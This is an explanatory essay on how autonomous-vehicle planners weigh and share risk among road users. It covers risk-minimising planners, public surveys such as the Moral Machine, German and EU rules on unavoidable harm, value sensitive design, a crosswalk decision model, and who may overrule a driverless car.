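The other road users followed fixed trajectories and did not react to the car, so the researchers left out the responsibility term. Many scenarios were also unusually hard. According to Geisslinger, the winning planners in a 2023 competition on the same platform solved only 36% of the scenarios in one phase and 50% in the other.

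In his thesis, Geisslinger ran each of the three terms as a separate planner. Minimising total risk caused the least harm overall. Equalising risk caused more harm to the car's occupants and much less to pedestrians and cyclists. Minimising the greatest possible harm, the term meant to protect the worst-off, produced the highest individual risks of the three, above 0.3 for some pedestrians and cyclists. A plausible reason is that this term ignores how likely a collision is.

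### Risk from the other person's side

In a 2023 reply in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Kirchmair and Paulo objected that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that the principles can conflict, according to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026).

Tolksdorf and colleagues criticise the planner for estimating everyone's risk using only the information available to the car. Suppose the car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and then cuts in. The car may rate the manoeuvre as safe because it has a precise plan, but the other driver cannot predict what it will do. They also say that the planner ignores differences in how badly a collision would hurt each party. This second criticism seems too strong, because the planner's harm formula gives a cyclist and a car passenger different values.

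One planner estimates two risks for each encounter. The first reflects the car's uncertainty about the other road user, and the second reflects that road user's uncertainty about the car. An "egoistic" version minimises only the first risk, an "altruistic" version minimises only the second, and a "collective" version minimises the average of both. These versions correspond roughly to social value orientations of 0°, 90° and 45°, respectively.

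The tests covered 683 scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 at merges and 65 from recorded highway traffic. Compared with the egoistic version, the collective version raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%, with equal or lower total risk. The altruistic version had the highest total risk because it put the car at much greater risk but did not consistently make others safer than the collective version did.

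Sharing the risk slowed the car only slightly. At the T-junctions, the collective version covered about 1% less distance than the egoistic one. In one merging scenario, the car took a narrow gap when other drivers could predict its movements well, and otherwise slowed down and merged further back.

These percentages come from the planner's own risk estimates, not from injuries, and the other vehicles again did not react. Tolksdorf and colleagues also set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, at three levels, because models that estimate it are still at an early stage. A real car would have to estimate whether a driver had seen it, and might take a narrow gap because it wrongly estimated that the driver had.

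### When the harm estimates are wrong

A small error in estimating harm can change which trajectory has the lower total. In the earlier example, A has the lower total, at 0.0011 compared with 0.0012 for B. If a collision would do the cyclist 20% more harm than the planner estimates, the totals become 0.00130 for A and 0.00128 for B, so B has the lower total. The order changes when the harm to the cyclist is about 17% above the estimate.

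The planner's estimates of harm can be wrong because the car does not know how many people are in another vehicle or where they sit. In US crash records, collisions on the driver's side looked worse than the same collisions on the passenger's side, because the driver's seat is always occupied and the passenger seat often is not. Geisslinger corrected for this by treating both sides alike. Otherwise, the planner would have given less protection to people in the passenger seat.

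The collision probabilities are uncertain too. Tolksdorf and colleagues used the same prediction network as Geisslinger's planner and found that it often made physically impossible predictions and was overconfident about the first moments of each prediction. They replaced predictions that exceeded an acceleration limit with those of a simpler model.

Accurate estimates can also create bad incentives, as in Goodall's example of a car that hits a helmeted motorcyclist to spare one without a helmet. The same problem can arise without a crash. Suppose a car drives between two motorcyclists, and a collision would do the helmeted rider half as much harm as the other. The chance of hitting either one halves with every extra 20 cm of space. To minimise total risk, the car moves 10 cm from the middle towards the helmeted rider, which lowers the total by 6% but raises that rider's risk by 41%. Both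 riders now face the same risk, so a rule that equalises risk would put the car in the same place. Near this car, the helmet no longer makes its wearer safer than the other rider.

Designers can avoid this by leaving helmets out of the harm estimate. The car then stays in the middle, but total risk is slightly higher. Geisslinger's planner leaves out helmets but includes mass. It estimates less harm to people in a heavy car, so minimising total risk can mean leaving that car less space. Someone who bought the car for safety would lose part of the benefit. Leaving a heavy car less space is easier to defend than penalising people for wearing helmets, because a heavy car also puts other people in more danger.

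### The social dilemma and the Moral Machine

One way to choose the weights that determine who bears risk is to ask the public. In *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan ran six online surveys of 182 to 451 participants each. Participants read about a car that could save pedestrians only by sacrificing its passenger. In the first survey, 76% said it was more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians.

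But people preferred a car that would protect them when they were the passenger. In the last survey, participants rated how likely they were to buy an autonomous vehicle, from 0 to 100. The median was 59 without regulation and 21 if the government required cars to sacrifice passengers to save more people. The researchers warned that such a requirement could cause more deaths by slowing the adoption of safer cars.

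Later studies disagree about how selfish people are. Geisslinger notes that some studies that described outcomes as chances of survival, instead of certain deaths, found people willing to accept risk to themselves for others. This difference matters because a controller can rarely be certain what the outcome will be.

The Moral Machine, an online experiment by Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Each question showed a car with failed brakes and two possible outcomes. In one example, the car can go straight and kill two doctors and a baby, or swerve into a barrier and kill a large man, a large woman and three babies. Across the questions, the victims varied in number, age, sex, fitness and social status, in whether they were human or animal, and in whether they were crossing legally.

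The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. These preferences varied between cultures. For example, the preference for sparing the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries.

The Moral Machine is useful evidence about moral opinion but a poor guide to designing a controller. In its questions, the deaths are certain and the car has two options, whereas a real planner chooses among thousands of trajectories, each of which slightly changes several small risks. A preference for saving two people over one does not show how much extra risk to a passenger is acceptable to give a cyclist another 20 cm of space. The car also cannot detect whether a pedestrian is a doctor, and European rules would not let it use that information.

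People's answers also depend on how researchers ask. Geisslinger cites studies in which people answered less consistently under time pressure, and others in which their answers changed with their role in the scene or the realism of the simulation. Even a stable majority opinion could be wrong. The surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues are more useful for showing manufacturers' incentives than for setting weights.

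Geisslinger designed a survey that asks about risk directly. Each of its nine questions describes two people and two options, without mentioning cars. One question reads as follows:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Total risk | Difference in risk | Greatest harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 80% chance of a harm of 0.6 | No risk | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| Option B | 70% chance of a harm of 0.4 | 20% chance of a harm of 1.0 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 1.0 |

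The total is the same for both, so the answer shows whether the participant cares more about equality or about preventing the greatest harm. After nine answers, software finds the three weights that best fit them.

The answers of the 247 usable participants gave average weights of 53.5% to total risk, 34.7% to the greatest harm and 11.7% to equality. For 80.6% of participants, some set of weights fitted all nine answers, compared with about 7% if answers were random. With the average weights, the planner would pick trajectory B in the cyclist example if both trajectories had the same greatest harm. These weights also avoid the fault in which raising the safest person's risk lowers the cost.

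Most participants were from Germany, and most were men aged 20 to 30. Geisslinger recruited them mainly through social media, so their averages do not represent the public. The chances of harm in the example were between 20% and 80%, while the risks a car deals with on an ordinary street are thousands of times smaller. People might weigh equality differently when the risks are that small.

### German rules on unavoidable harm

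In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry published 20 guidelines for automated driving. Four of them, as Geisslinger summarises them, bear directly on unavoidable accidents:

- Designers must build the system so that dilemmas do not arise.
- People take priority over animals and property.
- The system must not count lives against each other or sacrifice bystanders.
- It must not distinguish between people by personal characteristics such as age or sex.

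In 2021 Germany added rules on unavoidable harm to its Road Traffic Act. A driverless car must have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If some harm is unavoidable, the system must give human life the highest priority. If the car cannot avoid endangering one life or another, it must not weigh those lives by personal characteristics. European Union rules include the same ban. They also forbid the car from putting its occupants' lives above those of people outside it, and require it to take account of road users' vulnerability.

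Geisslinger's harm estimate complies with the ban because it leaves out age and sex. This makes it less accurate, since the same collision usually injures an 80-year-old cyclist more severely than a 20-year-old. The car gives both cyclists the same space, even though the older one needs more.

The ban on counting lives against each other is harder to apply. The commission accepts balancing risks, which includes minimising total risk. But as the probability of a collision approaches 100%, choosing the lower total becomes sacrificing one person to save two. An EU expert group treats dilemmas as the extreme case of managing risk, so the same formula covers both a routine overtaking manoeuvre and a choice between lives. Neither the guidelines nor the law specifies the probability at which balancing risks becomes counting lives.

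The rule about bystanders raises a similar problem. Suppose two pedestrians step into the road without looking, and each faces a risk of 0.3 if the car brakes in its lane. If the car swerves, they are safe but someone on the pavement faces a risk of 0.4. Minimising total risk makes the car swerve, because 0.4 is less than 0.6. If the responsibility term discounts the two pedestrians' risk by r = 0.5, their combined risk counts as 0.3 and the car stays in its lane. The car still swerves if r is below a third.

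Designers could instead forbid the car from putting any extra risk on bystanders. Taken literally, this rule would stop the car from moving 20 cm towards the pavement to give an oncoming cyclist more room.

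## Deciding whose values count and checking the result

The weights from Geisslinger's survey came mostly from young German men, and pedestrians over 70 might have chosen different ones. Whatever method engineers use to build an objective, people have to decide whose wishes go into it and check whether the finished car behaves accordingly.

### A design loop for values

Batya Friedman and colleagues developed value sensitive design to make such decisions part of ordinary engineering. *Designing AI for Explainability and Verifiability*, which applies the method to autonomous vehicles, divides it into three kinds of investigation:

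- Conceptual: designers list the stakeholders and their values, and look for conflicts.
- Empirical: they use surveys, observation and other data to find out what those people need, including where people's stated wishes differ from what they care about in practice.
- Technical: they work out which values the hardware and software can support.

Each investigation can send the designers back to another. They build prototypes, run small trials and revise the design until it fits the values.

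To code a value, designers first turn it into norms, then turn those into requirements. For a car approaching a blind crossing, the value might be pedestrians' safety, and the norm might be that the car must always be able to stop for someone it has not yet detected. The requirement could be a top speed that falls as less of the crossing is visible. Another team could start from the same value and require the car to stop at every blind crossing.

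Millar, Paz and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Addressing Ethical Considerations in the Engineering of Automated Vehicles*, considered the method too open-ended for engineers to use routinely, so they turned it into a four-hour workshop. They tried it with 16 people from companies linked to a car research centre at Stanford. In the task, a car is 100 feet (30 metres) from a crossing on a street with a 25 mph (40 km/h) limit. A pedestrian at the kerb has a 20% chance of stepping out. The participants worked through five steps:

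1. List the people and groups that the car affects, directly or indirectly, aiming for at least 20.
2. Choose three to five of them and write down their goals, such as getting home, and their values, such as mobility.
3. Describe up to four conflicts between these values.
4. Try to resolve one conflict.
5. Sketch a solution and present it.

For the fourth step, the workbook suggests dissolving the conflict so that both sides get what they want, finding a compromise, or sacrificing one value to satisfy the other. A footbridge would dissolve this conflict, but a controller has to use the street as it is. As in the earlier example of a pedestrian stepping out, the car needs about 18 metres to stop from 40 km/h, so it can watch the pedestrian for about a second before braking hard. If it brakes at once, it can brake more gently, at 2.5 m/s², but four times out of five it would be braking for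 a pedestrian who would have stayed on the kerb.

Everyone in the workshop had ties to the car industry, so they were guessing when they listed the pedestrian's values on their whiteboards. The empirical investigation is supposed to correct such guesses, but a four-hour session is too short for it.

### The hidden crossing

Thornton, Lewis and colleagues (2018), in *Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning*, used the method to build a working controller. They named safety, legality and mobility as values that human drivers balance and that the public will probably use to judge autonomous vehicles. The controller sets a car's speed near a crossing that another vehicle hides from view.

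A few months earlier, *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk* (Thornton, 2018) described an early version that ran only in simulation. In the simulation, a large vehicle stands just before a crosswalk on a two-lane road. The car has one path around the large vehicle, so the software chooses only the car's speed.

The software uses a partially observable Markov decision process, a model for choosing actions when part of the situation is hidden. It has four parts:

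- The state is the car's speed, its position along a 60-metre path, and whether a pedestrian is crossing.
- The action is a percentage of the desired speed, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10.
- The observation is the size of the area that the lidar cannot see, together with a detector's report of whether a pedestrian is crossing.
- The reward scores each combination of state and action.

Because the software cannot be sure of the state, it keeps a belief, which is a probability for every possible state. After each observation it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

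new belief in a state ∝ chance of the observation in that state × chance of having reached that state

Suppose the software estimates a 20% chance that someone is on the crossing, and the detector then reports nobody. If the view is clear and the detector misses one pedestrian in 20, the chance falls to about 1%. If a parked vehicle blocks so much of the view that the detector misses four in five, the chance falls only to about 17%. (Both figures assume no false alarms.) The car should therefore stay cautious when its detector reports nobody but its view is poor.

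The early version has three rewards, which correspond roughly to the three values:

| Event | Reward | Main value |
|---|---|---|
| The car reaches the end of the path | +100 | Mobility |
| The car does not yield to a pedestrian | −50 | Legality and safety |
| The car exceeds 6 m/s (22 km/h) when it cannot see a pedestrian crossing | −5 | Safety |

A car that responds in half a second and brakes at 5 m/s² stops in about 7 metres from 6 m/s and in 15 metres from 10 m/s, the scenario's top speed.

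An exact solution would take too much computing, so Thornton used an approximation. The software calculates how good each action would be in each state if all uncertainty disappeared after the next step, then averages the results, weighted by the probability it assigns to each state. This method assigns no value to creeping forward for a better view. Thornton considers it suitable because the car's actions do not gather information. That is debatable, since a car that edges past the parked vehicle sees more of the crossing.

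Thornton compared the model with two alternatives:

| Method | Pedestrian hidden | Pedestrian visible |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of the pedestrian | Stops for the pedestrian | Stops for the pedestrian |
| Slow down according to the size of the hidden area | Slows, then speeds up and narrowly misses the pedestrian | Stops for the pedestrian |
| Decision model | Slows to about 2 m/s and gets stuck behind the parked vehicle | Barely gets round the parked vehicle, then stops for the pedestrian |

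The car using the simple slowing rule nearly hit the hidden pedestrian because the rule did not account for who might be in the hidden area. The decision model avoided this but was too conservative, as Thornton acknowledges, partly because the separate steering controller plans over a shorter distance at low speed. By the time the car had slowed, it was too close to the parked vehicle for the controller to plan a path around it. Changing the rewards might not have fixed this problem.

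Both scenes contained a pedestrian, so the simulations tested safety and legality better than mobility. They could not show how much time the car would lose at an empty crossing.

Thornton and colleagues then tested their version in real time on an experimental vehicle on a closed course. Thornton's doctoral thesis adds a second pass through the design loop, which also ended with a vehicle test. These tests can reveal sensor and timing problems that a simulation misses, but people who use a crossing every day would have to judge whether the car gives them enough room and time.

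### Who sets the exchange rate

In the early version, the penalty for failing to yield is half the reward for finishing the route. Suppose going now is worth 100 if the crossing is empty and 50 if someone is on it, while waiting for a clear view is worth 90 because the car arrives later. Going now has the higher average value when the chance of a pedestrian is below 20%. If the engineers raise the penalty from 50 to 500, the threshold falls to 2%. Both versions are based on the same stakeholders and the same three values.

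The reward checks by Knox and colleagues also raise a question about how this function values yielding. If the car loses the 50 points only once, driving past a pedestrian to the end of the path earns a net 50 points, while waiting forever earns nothing. The model assumes that a pedestrian on the crossing stands still, so within the model the wait may never end. If the car loses the points at every time step, three steps of not yielding lose more than finishing earns, and the value of yielding then depends on the length of a step.

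Value sensitive design gives engineers a chance to notice such problems and a list of people to consult, but it does not determine how large the penalty should be. A team could ask pedestrians to judge several versions of the car and adjust the penalty accordingly, but it would still have to decide how to weigh their answers against passengers' answers.

### Responding to human reasons

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out a theory of meaningful human control, an idea that came from the debate about automated weapons. Its tracking condition requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. Its tracing condition requires that responsibility for the behaviour can be traced to someone who understands the system and can answer for it.

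A car can meet the tracking condition without anyone holding the steering wheel. If a cyclist becomes uneasy when a car follows closely, that unease is a reason for the car to drop back or overtake. A car that would behave the same way whether or not cyclists minded fails to track that reason, even if it never hits a cyclist.

Researchers at Delft University of Technology have tried to make the condition usable. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) asked 12 academics and six people from industry what a car should consider when planning a manoeuvre. They sorted the interview answers into 13 categories of reasons, including safety, traffic law, fairness, efficiency, comfort and local customs. They also assigned the reasons to levels, from moral principles down to split-second control. Efficiency,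 for instance, can affect the choice of route or the decision to overtake.

The experts disagreed about traffic law, which several treated as a moral baseline. One thought a car should depart from the posted speed limit to match surrounding traffic when keeping to the limit would add risk. The same expert wanted cars to obey the law at roundabouts even where local drivers routinely ignore it. The two answers are consistent if safety comes first and local custom alone doesn't justify breaking the law. Another expert pointed out that a car required to avoid all risk might never move.

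The researchers also showed the experts a video of a car behind a cyclist who is riding at half its speed. Solid double yellow lines forbid overtaking, the opposite lane is empty, and the passenger has an important meeting. The experts consistently put safety first but were more flexible about the law. The resulting framework lets a car depart from a traffic rule, within limits, when doing so is well justified and strict obedience would undermine other important values.

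The researchers found the experts through their own networks and referrals, so the sample can't show what the public thinks. The 13 categories aren't weighted, but they are useful as a checklist for designers, who would otherwise probably think first of safety and travel time.

### Scoring a trajectory by each party's reasons

Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, turned a similar scene into a calculation. Their score evaluates trajectories that another planner has produced:

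score = B × (w₁ × policymaker's score + w₂ × driver's score + w₃ × cyclist's score)

The weights w add up to 1, and B is a balance term. Each party's score is an average over the whole trajectory, from 0 to 1. The policymaker's score drops when the car crosses the centre line. The driver's score drops when the car spends too long behind the cyclist, and the cyclist's score drops when the car comes too close or follows closely for too long.

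In the simulation, a cyclist rides at 5 km/h on a road with a 30 km/h limit, no oncoming traffic and a ban on overtaking. The car can overtake with a small, medium or large gap, or stay behind. With equal weights, overtaking with the small gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest.

A score meant to include the cyclist's reasons oddly favours the closest pass. The formulas suggest two causes, the first of which is averaging. Suppose the cyclist wants 2 metres, and the car passes at 1 metre for 2 seconds of a 20-second trajectory. The cyclist's score drops to 0.82 during those seconds, but the average over the trajectory is still 0.98. Geisslinger's planner avoids this by using each person's highest risk at any moment.

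The second cause is the constants in the scoring formulas. Each metre over the centre line multiplies the policymaker's score by 0.82, and each second of following beyond the driver's tolerance does the same to the driver's score, so a metre counts as much as a second. The oncoming lane is 3.5 metres wide, so the policymaker's score cannot fall much below 0.5 while the car stays on the road, whereas the driver's score falls to 0.14 after ten seconds beyond the tolerance. Giving the three parties equal weight therefore does not make the comparison neutral, because the constants already determine how much one party's loss counts against another's.

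The balance term is supposed to stop designers from ignoring anyone:

B = (1 − D) × smallest weight / equal weight

D measures how far the weights are from equal. B is 1 when all the weights are equal and 0 when any of them is zero. With weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the formula gives about 0.40. (The paper reports 0.487, apparently because the calculation left out a division.)

But B depends only on the weights, so it multiplies every trajectory's score by the same amount and cannot change their order. If designers give the cyclist a weight of 0.01, all four scores become very small, and the car still chooses almost as if the cyclist did not matter. People can use B to detect lopsided weights only if they compare the scores under different weightings.

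Suryana and colleagues varied the weights. More weight on the cyclist favoured the large gap, and more weight on the policymaker favoured staying behind. Small changes in the weights sometimes switched the choice abruptly. The researchers do not say which weights are right. They acknowledge that a police officer may see crossing the line as simply legal or illegal, while their formula treats it as a matter of degree.

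The score could still be useful to a regulator because it requires only the planned trajectories, not the company's source code. The regulator could also work backwards from a chosen trajectory to the weights that would explain it, as in inverse reinforcement learning, though many sets of weights might fit.

### Priorities that depend on the trip

A fixed set of weights may be wrong for some trips. In AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025), Astrid Rakow of the German Aerospace Center and four other researchers propose "conflict-sensitive design". Designers start with scenes in which values could clash and use those scenes to decide which priorities should apply where.

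Engineers already define a car's operational design domain, meaning the road types, weather and speeds in which it can operate safely. The researchers would add a ranking of values for each context and rules for handing a decision to a person. Safety might always rank above comfort. Punctuality could rank above saving energy when the passenger is going to a meeting, but below it on a leisure trip. When neither of two values ranks higher, the car could ask the passenger or a fleet manager.

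This resembles a rulebook that leaves some pairs of rules unranked. A rulebook's developers finish the ranking before the car drives, but here a person can finish it during the trip.

The researchers also separate real conflicts from those that exist only in the parties' beliefs. Suppose two cars meet where the road narrows. One is in no hurry, but each expects the other to insist on going first, so both stop. A clear signal from either car would help, but changing the value of time in their objectives would not, because their goals are compatible and only their beliefs are wrong.

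A controller can hand a decision to a person only if there is time for an answer. In the researchers' opening example, a dog runs into the road, leaving a fraction of a second to brake and choose whether to swerve. Designers have to decide in advance how the car should respond. Passengers can reasonably choose between saving energy and arriving on time, but asking them to choose between their own punctuality and a cyclist's safety lets them decide for the cyclist as well.

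Priorities for a single trip can also miss effects that build up across a fleet. One car that takes a quiet residential street to save its passenger two minutes bothers hardly anyone. If 1,000 cars a day do the same, the residents have a busy road, even though no single trip involved a serious conflict between the passenger's interests and theirs.

### What the law leaves to developers

In 2016 the US regulator NHTSA asked developers to explain how they handled such conflicts. It invited them to submit a voluntary letter covering 15 design requirements, including "ethical considerations". According to Millar and colleagues, some manufacturers and engineering bodies supported the idea but objected that they had no method for doing it. NHTSA dropped the requirement a year later.

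Another approach is to compare the car with a good human driver. United Nations guidelines from 2023 include models of a "competent and careful" driver for situations such as another vehicle cutting in. Testers compare the car with the model driver on measurements such as following distance and time to collision. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a similar standard, the "careful and competent" driver, and leaves the detail to a statement of safety principles.

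Comparing the vehicle to a careful and competent driver works well when everyone benefits from the same action, as when a car brakes in time to avoid a crash. Suryana and colleagues note in their interview study that the comparison gives less guidance when interests conflict. One careful and competent driver might wait behind a cyclist for a kilometre, while another crosses the line to overtake as soon as the road is clear. Unless the safety principles cover such cases, developers will choose which behaviour the vehicle follows. Even Germany's rules on unavoidable harm, which state some priorities, don't specify the weights.

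In July 2026, the US regulator NHTSA warned about driverless vehicles that obstruct first responders. Later that month, it said it was speeding up work on the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles. A performance standard would specify what a car must be able to do and let the company design the car's objective. If the tests covered only ordinary driving, a car could pass them even if its objective gave no weight to delaying an ambulance.

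An opinion piece in Streetsblog, a US news site about streets and transport, argues that the tests should include situations where the normal rules don't apply, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Manufacturers would have to identify these situations and show what the car does in each, and what happens when its confidence drops. They would also publish a plain-language account of how their cars treat cyclists, school buses and emergency crews. Residents could then complain that a car hadn't behaved as its manufacturer promised, which is easier than trying to work out its cost function.

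Under California's 2026 rules, police can issue a notice to the company after a driverless car breaks a traffic law, which the officers who stopped the Waymo in San Bruno in 2025 could not do. The notices give regulators a record of violations but, like the videos of Tesla's robotaxis, do not show whether the objective was at fault. The company still decides how to fix the problem. The notices also do not cover behaviour that is legal but inconsiderate, such as passing a cyclist at the smallest permitted distance.

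### Who can overrule the car

A passenger's wishes, a remote operator's instructions and the car's own plan sometimes conflict during a trip. Suppose a car is waiting behind a stopped lorry. The passenger wants it to go round, and a remote operator watching through the car's cameras agrees, but the car detects a motorcycle coming the other way. If the operator's picture is half a second old and the motorcycle is travelling at 60 km/h, it is about 8 metres closer than it appears in the picture. The car's plan to keep waiting should prevail here, because it is based on the most recent measurements.

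A car with an absolute veto could also get stuck. If it mistakes a cloud of steam for a solid object, the operator may be the only one who can tell that the road is clear. One solution is to let the operator override the veto at walking pace. At 5 km/h, a car that responds in half a second and brakes at 5 m/s² stops in less than a metre, so a wrong decision would do little harm.

The passenger has the strongest claim when asking for more caution. Someone who feels ill or frightened should be able to make the car slow down or pull over without giving a reason. The car may still need to choose the place, since stopping on a railway crossing would be dangerous. A request to go faster or pass closer should count only within the limits that protect people outside the car, as with driving profiles.

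Police officers and firefighters sometimes need to overrule all three. Their orders can require the car to do something it would normally avoid, such as mounting a kerb to let an ambulance pass. The car has to recognise who is entitled to give orders, and a reflective vest isn't enough proof because anyone can buy one. The car could obey a gesture to stop from almost anyone but ask a remote operator to confirm an instruction to drive through a red light, although waiting for confirmation could delay an ambulance.

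The Streetsblog piece calls for remote operators to have defined powers instead of open-ended ones. Regulators would know which actions an operator can authorise, how the company logs them and how quickly it can withdraw that authority.

In driver-assistance systems that need a supervising human, the driver's decisions are supposed to override the system's, but that works only if the driver is paying attention. One expert in the Delft interviews warned that people cannot stay alert for long while merely supervising. Another stressed that the car must give a clear warning well before handing back control. This second expert also pointed out that people who feel unsafe may take over abruptly and create a new danger, so a smoother ride can prevent some overrides.

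Records of overrides can also help engineers correct the objective. If remote operators approve the same detour round a loading bay 500 times and refuse it twice, the car is probably too reluctant to cross the line there. The engineers should look at the two refusals before they lower the penalty for crossing, because someone may have been coming the other way.
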